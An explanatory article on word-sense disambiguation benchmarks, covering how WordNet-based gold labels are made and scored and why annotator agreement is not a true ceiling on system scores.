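# How annotator disagreement and fine-grained senses limit what word-sense benchmarks can measure

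## How a word-sense benchmark is built and scored

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing, from a fixed list, the sense a word has in a given context. For example, a program that translates English has to distinguish the "shot" in "flu shot" from the "shot" in "shot of whisky". The problem is about as old as the idea of machine translation. Navigli (2026), in *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, traces it to a 1949 memorandum in which Warren Weaver argued that a machine could not translate literary prose by swapping words one for one.

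Since 1998 researchers have mostly measured progress on the task with shared benchmarks. Annotators mark which dictionary sense each word in a text has. The sense they settle on is the gold label, and a system earns a point whenever it picks the same one. The score therefore depends on the labels as well as the system, and annotators often disagree about the labels, partly because dictionaries divide meanings very finely. A system that scores 80% may have picked the wrong sense for a fifth of the words, or many of the answers marked wrong may be ones that another annotator would have accepted.

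### WordNet and its senses

Annotators and systems must choose each word's sense from a list called the sense inventory. For English, this is nearly always WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. Its basic unit, which Miller (1995) describes in *WordNet*, is the synset, a set of synonyms that stand for one concept, usually with a short definition called a gloss. The noun "leaf" belongs to three synsets: the organ of a plant (with "foliage" as a synonym), a sheet of paper (with "folio"), and the hinged flap of a table or door. A word with several listed senses is polysemous, and a word with only one is monosemous. WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but not prepositions, pronouns or determiners.

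Most current benchmarks use WordNet 3.0, which has 155,287 distinct words and phrases, 117,659 synsets and 206,941 pairings of a word with a sense, according to the *wnstats* page of its documentation. Some words have many senses, such as the noun "field" with 17 and the verb "keep" with 22.

Each pairing has an identifier, called the sense key, which a benchmark stores as the label. The key for a field in the farming sense is field%1:15:00::. According to WordNet's *index.sense, sense.idx*, the manual page for these keys, the part before the percent sign is the dictionary form of the word and the 1 means "noun". The 15 is the number of the file in which WordNet's lexicographers keep the synset; WordNet's *lexnames* lists file 15 as nouns of spatial position. The 00 distinguishes senses of the same word within one file, and the two empty slots at the end matter only for certain adjectives.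 A field in the sense of an open plain has the key field%1:17:00::, because its synset is in file 17, with the natural objects. Benchmark builders prefer these keys to the dictionary's sense numbers because the numbers change from one version of WordNet to the next.

### How "fields" got its label

An item from Senseval-2, an evaluation held in 2001, illustrates the whole procedure. The organisers had researchers and students of linguistics label three Wall Street Journal articles. The item comes from an article about an English village, which describes what its writer calls one of the loveliest scenes in rural England: "An ancient stone church stands amid the fields", with the sound of bells coming from its tower.

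The annotator has to decide which of the 17 noun senses of "field" the writer meant. Most are easy to rule out, such as a battlefield or a branch of study, but at least two are plausible. WordNet defines one as "a piece of land cleared of trees and usually enclosed" and the other as an "extensive tract of level open land". A reader can picture the church without deciding between them.

In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) describe how three professional lexicographers reviewed doubtful items, including this one. The screen showed the word highlighted in its context, next to every WordNet candidate with its gloss and examples. Each reviewer picked the single best sense or declared the item unanswerable, and could write down a reason. Reviewers could not see one another's choices or which sense the benchmark had previously counted as correct,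 but the screen highlighted the candidates that an earlier annotation or an automatic system had marked as plausible. When at least two of the three chose the same sense, it became the gold label. For "fields", the label changed from the open plain, used in the previous edition of the benchmark, to the enclosed farmland, field%1:15:00::.

Snyder and Palmer (2004), in *The English All-Words Task*, report a different arrangement for Senseval-3, in which two annotators labelled every noun, verb and adjective, and a third person then settled and corrected the result. In both arrangements, two or three people decide the gold label for each item.

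Sometimes an annotator labels a word with more than one sense. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, give the example of a caption that refers the reader to a map "for the boundaries of the realms". The existing label for "boundaries" was a line or plane that marks the extent of something. Their linguist kept that label and added a second, a line that determines the limits of an area.

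### SemCor, the training corpus

Specialised systems need labelled text to learn from, and most use SemCor. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes how SemCor began. Taggers went word by word through the Brown Corpus, a collection of American writing that Brown University assembled in 1963–64, using a program that displayed the WordNet synsets for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. For "horse", in a sentence about horses, men and drowned oxen, the tagger could choose the animal, a sawhorse, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus or heroin. The context makes that choice easy, but some other choices are harder.

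If no sense fitted, the tagger left a comment, a lexicographer revised WordNet, and someone tagged the word again. The project thus improved the dictionary as well as labelling the text. This is one reason Miller and colleagues preferred to tag running text, where gaps in WordNet show up quickly.

SemCor now has 226,036 labelled words in 352 documents. It predates WordNet 3.0, so its labels have been converted automatically. The original labels used WordNet 1.6 according to *SemCor*, a description of the corpus by the corpus software company Sketch Engine, but other accounts give version 1.4.

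### Five test sets merged into one

For years each evaluation had its own file format and version of WordNet, which made scores hard to compare. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) merged five of these evaluations into the collection that most later work uses, usually called ALL.

| Test set | Original WordNet version | Documents | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
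| Senseval-2 | 1.7 | 3 | 2,282 | News articles |
| Senseval-3 | 1.7.1 | 3 | 1,850 | An editorial, a news story and fiction |
| SemEval-2007 | 2.1 | 3 | 455 | Nouns and verbs only |
| SemEval-2013 | 3.0 | 13 | 1,644 | Nouns only, various domains |
| SemEval-2015 | 3.0 | 4 | 1,022 | Biomedicine, mathematics and computing, social issues |
| ALL | 3.0 | 26 | 7,253 | |

To merge the datasets, Raganato and colleagues converted the older labels to WordNet 3.0, automatically where an existing mapping between versions gave a match with full confidence and by hand elsewhere. In the sets that needed manual conversion, it covered less than 10% of the items. They also dropped auxiliary verbs, ran the same software over every text to find parts of speech and dictionary forms, and corrected its output where it conflicted with the labels. The software had the wrong part of speech for 3.9% of the items. So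 the label on "fields", which someone first chose from WordNet 1.7, had been converted before any recent system was tested on it.

The result contains 4,300 nouns, 1,652 verbs, 955 adjectives and 346 adverbs. Two corrected editions have followed. Maru and colleagues released ALL_NEW in 2022, with 4,917 items, all polysemous. It leaves out SemEval-2007, which developers commonly use for tuning. Philippov and colleagues built lexEN from ALL_NEW in 2026, with 4,861 items. The farmland label for "fields" comes from lexEN.

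### What a system receives and returns

A system gets a sentence, the dictionary form of the target word and its part of speech, and must return a WordNet sense key. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) gives a typical example, a sentence about eyes with "a sort of cold fire burning behind them". The right answer is fire%1:12:00::, from WordNet's file of nouns for feelings. WordNet supplies the possible senses of "fire", so the system does not have to discover them.

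Two kinds of system compete on this task. The specialised ones train on sense-labelled text, chiefly SemCor, and also make use of WordNet's glosses:

- BEM (2020) turns the word in its context into one vector and each gloss into another, and picks the sense whose vector lies closest.
- ESCHER (2021) puts the sentence and all the candidate glosses into one long text and marks the stretch that contains the right gloss.
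- ConSeC (2021) extends ESCHER, and its strongest version also trains on the sense-tagged glosses and examples in WordNet itself.
- SANDWiCH (2025) is a cross-encoder, a model that reads the context and a candidate definition together. Its published result uses BabelNet, a larger resource that joins WordNet to Wikipedia and other sources.

The other kind is the general language model, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, which nobody has trained specifically for WSD. Researchers usually test these models with multiple-choice questions. The main prompt that Philippov and colleagues use marks the target word in its sentence and includes up to five sentences before it and one after. The prompt then gives a numbered list of candidate senses, 17 for "fields", with their glosses, synonyms and examples, starting with the most frequent sense. The model must reply with a number. For "fields" the sample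 reply is 1, which the testing program converts back to field%1:15:00::. This matches the gold label, so the item counts as correct.

Because the list of senses is supplied, the exam tests only whether a model can choose among senses that lexicographers have already separated. This is easier than producing the sense key unaided, which a model could fail to do because it did not know WordNet's inventory. Philippov and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve without the list.

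### From correct answers to a score

Most WSD papers report a score called F1, which combines two simpler ones. Suppose that a test has N items, and that a system answers A of them and gets C right. Its precision is C/A, the share of its answers that are correct. Its recall is C/N, the share of all items that it got right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2C / (A + N).

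A system that answers 900 of 1,000 items and gets 720 right has a precision of 80%, a recall of 72% and an F1 of 75.8%. If it answers every item, A equals N and the formula reduces to C/N, which is accuracy. Modern systems normally answer every item, so their F1 equals their accuracy, and Philippov and colleagues write "accuracy". The distinction matters for systems that skip items, as one trained only on SemCor may do when a test word never occurs there.

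The usual score is micro-averaged F1, which pools all the items, so a sense that appears fifty times counts fifty times as much as one that appears once. Macro-averaged F1, as Maru and colleagues compute it, scores each sense separately and then averages the scores, so rare senses count as much as common ones. On ALL_NEW, they report ESCHER's scores as 81.6 micro and 78.7 macro. They would like future work to report both, because a system can have a good micro average and still do poorly on rare senses.

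When an item has several gold labels, the standard scoring program gives full credit for any one of them. A system that returns either sense of "boundary" for the map caption gets the full point. An extra gold label can therefore raise a score but never lower it. The program gives no partial credit for a near miss. A system that answers "open plain" for the fields around the church loses as much as one that answers "battlefield", although a careful reader might make the first mistake and the second is absurd.

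The first-sense baseline shows what a system can score without using the context. It always chooses the sense that WordNet lists first, usually the most frequent one. Raganato and colleagues measured it at 65.2 on ALL. Its answer for "fields" is correct under the lexEN label.

### Agreement, human scores and ceilings

When gold labels come from people, it is useful to know how consistently people choose them. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items for which two annotators independently pick the same sense. Its weakness is that it includes agreement that would occur by chance. If one sense accounts for nearly all of a word's uses, two annotators who hardly look at the sentences will still match most of the time by both choosing that sense.

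Kappa corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Cohen's kappa, the common version for two annotators, calculates Ae from how often each annotator uses each sense. Suppose two annotators label 100 occurrences of a word with two senses, and each chooses the first sense 80 times and the second 20 times. They agree on 90 occurrences, so Ao is 0.90. By chance, they would both choose the first sense with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose the second with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so Ae is 0.68. Kappa is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69.

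The same 90% agreement can give a much higher or much lower kappa. If both annotators had split their choices evenly, Ae would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. If each had chosen the first sense 95 times, and they had never agreed on an occurrence of the second, Ae would be 0.905 and kappa slightly below zero. The annotators would then have shown no shared ability to recognise the rarer sense, despite their 90% agreement.

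Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among three or more annotators. It averages agreement over all pairs of annotators and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled choices. Philippov and colleagues use it for their three lexicographers. In WSD, each word has its own list of senses, so researchers have to work out chance agreement word by word or make a simplifying assumption, for instance that a person who guesses will pick every candidate equally often. For "field", that assumption would put chance agreement at 1/17, about 6%.

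Agreement is easy to confuse with two other quantities, the human score and the ceiling. A human score is what a person gets when tested against the gold labels as a system would be. A ceiling is the best possible system's expected score against those labels. The literature has often used one number for all three. The 80% that papers commonly cite as human performance on WSD did not come from testing people. Maru and colleagues point out that papers cite it because it is the highest recorded agreement between annotators.

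An annotator's score against the gold labels can be much higher than the agreement between annotators. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 items and an adjudicator sides with each of them on ten of the other 20, their agreement is 80%, but each scores 90% against the gold labels. In a real test, a human expert scored a similar 91.25% on 400 random items from ALL_NEW (365 correct), while GPT-4o scored 82.5% (330 correct), according to Philippov and colleagues' account of a 2025 study by Meconi and others. The highest score a system could reach depends on how many gold labels are wrong and how many reflect a choice between two defensible senses that no system could predict from the sentence, so neither 80% nor 91.25% is a ceiling.

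Papers also use "ceiling" in other senses, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Raganato and colleagues give a ceiling of 91.5 on ALL for systems trained on SemCor. This is the highest score such a system can reach, given that some test words never appear in its training data. Maru and colleagues set aside items with technical faults or no suitable sense in WordNet, then give a ceiling of 91.1%, the share of the remaining gold labels that a linguist accepted on review. The linguist could see the existing labels while judging them, so this figure does not measure human performance in the way the expert's 91.25 does, even though the two numbers are close.

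## From annotator agreement to a limit on scores

Annotator disagreement limits the score a WSD system can reach, but the limit is usually higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Many papers wrongly treat the agreement rate itself as the limit, reasoning that if two people choose the same sense for only 80% of items, a program can't be expected to match either of them more often. How far the limit exceeds the agreement rate depends on why the annotators disagree and on how the benchmark turns their choices into gold labels.

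### An assumption from 1992

Gale, Church and Yarowsky wrote *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* in 1992, when many papers on the task avoided reporting numbers. To judge how good their own programs were, they looked for a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the score from ignoring context and always choosing a word's most common sense, which averaged 75% over thirty ambiguous nouns. For the ceiling, they assumed that agreement between human judges is the main limit on scores, and they cautiously called it the "limit of our ability to measure performance".

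In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted example sentences for twelve common nouns into piles by sense, and their average agreement was 68%. That is below the 75% that a program gets without looking at the sentence, which should have raised doubts about treating agreement as a ceiling. The two figures come from different words, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but Gale and colleagues saw that such a low ceiling left no room to tell good systems from bad ones.

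They responded by changing the task. Five judges read 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and decided whether a word had the same sense in both. This gave a much higher figure, 96.8%, but it measures how often a judge sided with the majority, and each judge's own vote counted towards that majority. The individual results imply that agreement between two judges was lower, at about 94%. So even this early paper used two different quantities for the upper bound.

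### When some gold labels are wrong

The simplest way to test the claim is to work out what a system should score when some labels are wrong. Let a be the system's true accuracy, g the share of gold labels that are right, and k the number of senses to choose from. Assume the system's errors are independent of the label errors, and every wrong sense is equally likely.

The system can then earn a point in two ways. It may be right on an item whose label is also right, which has probability ag. Or the system and the label may both be wrong and happen to land on the same wrong sense. There are k − 1 wrong senses, so this has probability (1 − a)(1 − g)/(k − 1). The expected score is

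S = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g)/(k − 1).

If a system is right 95% of the time, a word has five senses, and 91% of the labels are right (roughly the share that the linguist in Maru and colleagues' review accepted), the first term is 0.95 × 0.91 = 0.8645 and the second is 0.05 × 0.09/4, or about 0.001. The system scores 86.6%, more than eight points below its true accuracy. A perfect system scores g, or 91%. The formula does not include the agreement between annotators.

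Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general version. They allow some mistakes to be more common than others, as long as annotators give each class its right label more often than any single wrong one. A perfect classifier still gets the best expected score, which is one minus the labels' error rate. Their proof assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the right answer, not on the particular item. That is doubtful for word senses, since annotators surely make more mistakes on a sentence like the one about the church amid the fields. But Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that the best possible system still scores highest if, for every item, the errors don't change which label is most likely.

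What happens to systems that are less than perfect? Rearranging the formula gives

S = (1 − g)/(k − 1) + a × [g − (1 − g)/(k − 1)].

This is a straight line in a. With g = 0.91 and k = 5, the number in square brackets is 0.8875, so each extra point of true accuracy adds about 0.89 of a point to the score. Two systems with true accuracies of 95% and 97% would differ by 1.8 points instead of 2. The better system still has the higher expected score, provided the labels are right more often than random guesses.

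Toner and Storkey derive the same straight line in terms of error rates. To check it, they trained a network on images of handwritten digits after randomly changing 36% of the labels. The scores on faulty and on correct labels fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

They also prove that this is the only kind of label error that preserves the order for every possible set of systems and data. Word-sense errors are different, because someone who mislabels "fields" will choose the open plain far more often than the battlefield. In one of their experiments, with 42% label noise that turned classes into particular other classes, the decision tree that scored best on the faulty labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. Neural networks did much better. In 93% of the settings they tried, including many with uneven errors, using scores on faulty labels to decide when to stop training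 worked about as well as using scores on correct ones. Faulty labels therefore work better in practice than the theory suggests, at least for choosing between versions of one network.

The more serious danger is a system that makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Imagine a test of 1,000 items, 90 of which have a wrong gold label, and two systems:

- System X is right on 950 items, and its errors are independent of those in the labels. Its expected score is the 86.6% from before.
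- System Y is right on only 930 items. Of its 70 errors, 40 fall on items with a wrong label and repeat that wrong label exactly. It loses points on its other 30 errors and on the 50 items where it is right and the label is wrong, so it scores 92%.

The less accurate system scores more than five points higher. It also beats a perfect system, which would score 91%. This could happen if both the annotators and System Y are biased towards whichever sense WordNet lists first.

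In other fields, correcting benchmark labels has had mixed effects on model rankings. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) recounts a 2021 study by Northcutt and others in which corrections to two well-known image benchmarks left the order of models unchanged. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports large changes in rank after corrections to a test of writing database queries.

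### When annotators make mistakes

Now suppose that each item has one right sense and that each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or when both choose the same wrong sense:

Ao = p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1).

If annotators are right 85% of the time and there are five senses, two annotators will agree about 73% of the time (0.7225 + 0.0056). A perfect system tested against a single annotator's labels would match them whenever that annotator was right, so it would score 85%, which is above the 73% ceiling of the traditional view.

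The perfect system would score higher still against a majority vote. The probability that at least two of three annotators are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which here is about 94%. In another 4% of cases, all three annotators choose different senses, so there is no majority. If the organisers drop those items, the perfect system scores 98% on the rest.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Agreement between two | Perfect system against one annotator | Perfect system against a two-of-three vote |
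|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% | 97% |
| 85% | 73% | 85% | 94% |
| 80% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 51% | 70% | 78% |

Agreement between two annotators is lower than the score a perfect system would get when compared with one of them, because errors by either annotator reduce agreement, while only that one annotator's errors reduce the system's score.

To score above the agreement figure against one annotator's labels, a system has to be more accurate than an annotator, because the two formulas are the same except that the system's accuracy a replaces one of the p's. Treating agreement as the upper limit in this setting therefore assumes that no system can be more accurate than an individual annotator. Against a vote, a system can exceed the agreement figure even if that assumption holds. A system that is right 85% of the time, like the annotators, would score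 about 80% against the vote of three, well above their 73% agreement.

We can also calculate p from the agreement rate. If annotators agree on 80% of items, the figure WSD papers usually quote, and there are five senses, then p is 89%. A perfect system would score 89% against one such annotator and 97% against a vote of three. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates of the real ceiling, because real annotators do not make independent mistakes spread evenly over five senses.

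### When a sentence has no single right answer

Both calculations assume that every item has one right sense. That may not be true for the fields around the church. The writer may not have had either WordNet sense in mind, and good readers may disagree without any of them making a mistake.

Suppose that readers of a sentence choose sense i with probability pᵢ. Two readers who choose independently agree with probability

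Ao = Σpᵢ².

A system that has to name one sense does best by naming the most popular one. It then matches a randomly chosen reader with probability max pᵢ, the share of readers who choose that sense. If readers split 60/40 between two senses, two randomly chosen readers agree 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, while the best system matches a reader 60% of the time.

The best score can never be lower than the agreement. Replacing one of the two factors in each pᵢ² with the largest probability cannot lower the sum, and since the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is exactly max pᵢ. The best score equals the agreement only if everyone chooses the same sense or if all the chosen senses are equally popular, as in a 50/50 split. Otherwise the best score is higher, because the system always picks the most popular sense and readers sometimes do not.

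There is a limit in the other direction too. The square of the largest probability is one of the terms in Σpᵢ², so it cannot exceed the whole sum. Together these give

Ao ≤ best expected score ≤ √Ao.

An agreement of 52% therefore means the best possible score against one reader's labels is between 52% and 72%. The same two limits hold for averages over a whole test. They also hold when annotators make mistakes, since mistakes are another source of variation in their choices.

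Voting changes the ceiling here too. With a 60/40 split, the more popular sense wins a vote of three 65% of the time. If a thousand people voted, it would win practically every time, and a system could score close to 100% even though four readers in ten would still prefer the other sense. A high score would show that the system can predict the majority's choice, but it wouldn't show that the minority was wrong.

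For this reason, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) separates scoring against one random annotator, against the majority, and against the whole distribution of choices. It applies the formula above to emotion labels, written as a lowest possible error of 1 − max pᵢ. However, the pᵢ are unknown, and a few annotators per item give misleading estimates of them. If annotators overall would split 60/40 on a sentence, three of them can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the larger share is either 100% or 67%. On average it is 76%, which is 16 points above the true ceiling of 60%.

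Better statistical methods exist, but they give different results. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each, Inoshita sorted the labels into seven classes and estimated the lowest possible error at 26% to 39%, depending on the method. The classifier he examined had an error of 39%, so it could have anywhere from 0 to 13 points of improvement left. The only conclusion that held up in his checks was that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. The same problem applies to word-sense tests, which have two or three annotators per item.

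Agreement is easier to estimate than the ceiling. If many groups of three annotators labelled 60/40 sentences, their average pairwise agreement would come out at the correct 52%. Agreement is therefore worth measuring, as long as we use it to find a range for the ceiling and not as the ceiling itself.

### When annotators share a bias

All of this depends on annotators choosing independently, and two kinds of dependence can spoil it.

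In the first case, annotators influence each other directly. Suppose two annotators discuss every 60/40 sentence until they settle on a sense. Their agreement is 100%, but an outsider still cannot predict their choice more than 60% of the time, so agreement really is higher than the ceiling. A similar but milder effect occurs when an annotator can see an earlier label while choosing.

In the second, annotators work separately but make some of the same mistakes. They are again right 85% of the time overall, but on one item in ten they all choose the same wrong sense, perhaps because the first gloss in the list is misleading. On the other items they are right about 94% of the time. Their agreement rises from 73% to 90%, but a system that is always right still scores only 85% against one annotator and 89% against a vote of three. The highest score against one annotator, 95%, goes to a system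 that copies the annotators' shared mistakes and gets everything else right.

High agreement is therefore poor evidence of good labels unless there is reason to think the annotators' errors are independent. *JABER* (2026), which presents a method for checking labels from people and language models, starts from the fact that judges may agree because a label is right or because they share a bias. Shared bias is a particular concern when language models do some of the labelling, because models from the same family, or with the same prompt, tend to make the same errors. Five such models may supply much less evidence than five independent people. The reviewers of lexEN could not see each other's choices, but they saw the same candidates highlighted on their screens, so their errors may not have been independent either.

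Systems can also learn bias from their training labels. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta showed that machine learning tolerates unreliable labels well as long as the disagreement looks like random noise. If the disagreement has a pattern, the system learns the pattern as if it were part of the task, and its score on similar labels looks better than it should.

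Where annotators make errors can matter more than how often they make them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated drug trial in which annotators record side effects. An annotator who made random errors weakened the drug's measured effect to 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one group of patients, producing estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, depending on the group.

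### Systems that score above agreement

The arithmetic shows that a system can exceed annotator agreement, but for a long time nobody seems to have checked whether real systems do. Boguslav and Cohen looked into it in 2017 in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They and a professional literature search service searched for the origin of the claim that agreement limits machine performance. They found six papers that state the claim outright, including Gale and colleagues' and a 2006 paper on word senses by Navigli, but none that cites a source, so apparently no one had ever established it.

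They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, whose scores were higher than the agreement between annotators. Most processed medical text, for example to find heart attacks in patient records. One was built to detect lies in recordings of real trials, a task on which people do barely better than chance. The median agreement for these 20 systems was 0.75, and the median score was 0.836.

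The search looked specifically for such results, so it doesn't show that they are common. Some of the comparisons are also rough. The papers mostly set F1 beside agreement, and where the agreement figure is kappa, the comparison is fair only if chance agreement is close to zero. Otherwise kappa will be lower simply because it corrects for chance. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are not noise, because scores and agreement rise and fall together (with a rank correlation of 0.81 among the 20 systems). That argument is weak, since easy tasks would raise both. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute a claim about an upper limit. Scores have now passed the supposed limit in WSD too, where ESCHER's 81.6 on ALL_NEW is slightly above the 80% agreement that papers used to cite.

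Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to study the problem. In the first, two imaginary annotators sort items into two classes. Each item is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and an annotator puts it in class 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An item with a large positive x nearly always goes in class 1, while one near zero could go in either class. Both annotators label the same 100 test items, and each labels half of 1,000 training items. The researchers then train logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the training labels and compare its answers on the test items with each annotator's.

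Over 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, compared with 0.58 for the annotators against each other. Kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators. The formulas for split readers predict these results. Averaged over the bell curve, Σpᵢ² is about 59% and max pᵢ is about 67%. The model does better because it always gives the likelier answer, while the annotators sometimes give a less likely one.

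In a second, more realistic set of simulations, Richie and colleagues varied four things: how far apart the annotators' standards were, how consistently each annotator applied them, how much information the annotators had that the model lacked, and whether the model answered partly at random. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times. The model's score exceeded the agreement between annotators in 46 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information the annotators used, and in seven of them it also answered partly at random.

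The model's advantage grew when the annotators had different standards. If one is strict and the other lenient, the model learns a standard in between, which is closer to each of theirs than theirs are to each other. The model also had an advantage in the case the researchers considered realistic, where the annotators had a respectable kappa of 0.61 and slightly different standards, and the model lacked some of the information.

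In the simulations, the same two annotators labelled both the training and test items, so the model could learn their habits. A WSD system normally trains on SemCor and is tested on labels from other annotators, who sometimes followed different guidelines. It may also be given less of the text than the annotators had. Both differences would make it harder for the system to exceed annotator agreement, but neither makes agreement an upper limit.

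The claim that annotator agreement limits system scores is easy to refute, but people had several reasons to believe it. Richie and colleagues suggest that for decades most systems were not good enough to test it. Agreement and scores also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it look as if low agreement keeps scores low. And the belief is flattering, since a system that reaches the supposed limit seems to have solved the task. The belief has also caused practical problems. SimLex-999, a test of how similar words are in meaning, was created partly because systems had reached the agreement level on older tests, though they may still have had room to improve on them.

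### From agreement back to accuracy

If nobody knows the right answers, one cannot directly measure how accurate the annotators are. Agreement nevertheless puts a limit on it. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, start from the fact that two annotators who are both right must agree. The agreement rate is therefore at least as high as the probability that both are right. If one annotator's being right makes the other no less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. For two equally accurate annotators this means Ao ≥ p², so

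p ≤ √Ao.

With the 73% agreement from the earlier example, the limit is 85.3%, just above the true 85%. With 80% agreement, it is 89.4%. The general version uses the average agreement over all pairs of annotators. To be strictly valid, it must also count each annotator as agreeing perfectly with themselves, which makes the limit looser when there are few annotators. Leaving out these self-pairs gives a closer approximation.

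Under a second theorem, a system's score against the human labels is a lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that on the items where the label is wrong, the system is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. This holds for the system that scored 86.6% with a true accuracy of 95%, and for System Y, which scored 92% with a true accuracy of 93%. If System Y had copied 60 of the 90 wrong labels instead of 40, while still making 70 errors in total, it would have failed the condition and scored 96%, above its true accuracy.

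When the lower limit for a system is above the upper limit for the annotators, Xu and colleagues conclude that the system is more accurate than the average annotator. They checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people had to find the commonest colour or shape in 100 images, and the assumptions held. They then turned to existing language benchmarks:

- On SNLI, where one has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they put the annotators' accuracy at no more than 88%, or 90% with the stricter formula. The best system scored 92%, and they were over 99.9% confident that it was better than the average annotator.
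- On a test that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the best system scored 97%, against limits of 94% and 96%. Their confidence was only 47% to 62%, partly because the test is much smaller.
- With five grades of sentiment instead of two, no system came near the limit of 66%.

If annotators make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and the upper limit on their accuracy becomes higher than it should be but still holds. The lower limit for the system is less secure because it assumes that the system hasn't learned those mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable answers wherever possible to check the assumptions.

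### How far low agreement limits scores

Low agreement still limits scores. When a test takes each label from a single annotator, and annotators choose independently, a system's expected score cannot exceed the square root of the annotators' agreement rate. If they agree on half the items, no system's expected score can exceed about 71%, however well it understands the text. If they agree on 80%, the upper bound is about 89%.

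Combining several people's judgements raises the limit on scores, sometimes by a great deal. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports an extreme case, using ratings of how safe a street looks. The reliability of individual ratings was only 0.138, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a model could in principle have reached a correlation of 0.737 with the averaged ratings. The model tested reached 0.262. These results are correlations rather than accuracies, but voting raises the limit on accuracy in the same way. The limit applies only to the group of people who gave the ratings, since another group might see the streets differently.

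It helps to report a typical person's score separately from the score an ideal model could reach, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) does for another set of subjective ratings. The typical person's score comes from comparing each rater with the average of the others. The ideal model's score is an estimate for a model with none of an individual rater's quirks.

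Word-sense benchmarks rarely use one annotator's labels directly. An adjudicator or a vote usually settles disagreements, and then the square-root limit no longer applies. Two tests with the same 80% agreement can have different ceilings. If the disagreements come from carelessness, a good adjudicator can correct nearly all of them, and a perfect system could score close to 100%. If they come from sentences that fit two senses equally well, the adjudicator has to choose between them more or less arbitrarily, and even the best system will miss about half of those items.

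## How often people agree on senses and what lowers agreement

Published averages for how often people choose the same sense range from 53% to more than 95%. Part of the spread comes from how researchers organised the labelling, such as whom they hired and which words they picked. The rest comes from the words themselves. The same annotators can agree well on one word and poorly on another, mainly because some words' senses are hard to tell apart.

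### Five studies and their figures

The lowest and highest figures in the table below both date from 1999. Ng, Lim and Foo, in *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, compared two sets of labels for the same sentences from the Brown Corpus. One set came from SemCor and the other from a separate team's DSO corpus, which covers 191 of the most common English nouns and verbs. Kilgarriff (1999), in *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging*, described the first Senseval, whose organisers wanted labels to be as consistent as possible. The table also includes Jorgensen's experiment, the Senseval-3 texts, and the Senseval-2 verbs that Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum studied in *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*.

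| Study | Annotators | Material | Dictionary | What the figure compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jorgensen, in Gale and colleagues | Nine subjects | 12 common nouns | None at first | Individual people | 68% |
| Ng and colleagues | Two separate teams | 191 common nouns and verbs, 30,315 sentences | WordNet | One team's labels with the other's | 57% |
| Kilgarriff | Professional lexicographers | 4 words, 1,057 sentences | Hector | Two sets of adjudicated labels | 95.5% |
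| Palmer and colleagues | Trained linguists | 29 verbs | WordNet | Individual people | 71% |
| Snyder and Palmer | Linguists with experience of WordNet | About 5,000 words of running text | WordNet | Individual people | 72.5% |

Jorgensen's subjects sorted sentences into piles by meaning. They had no list of senses in their first session and saw dictionary definitions only when they repeated the task a week or two later. Half the nouns, such as "head", "way" and "side", had many meanings. Jorgensen suspected that lexicographers relied too much on one person's intuition and wanted to know how much people differ, so she had no reason to make the task easy.

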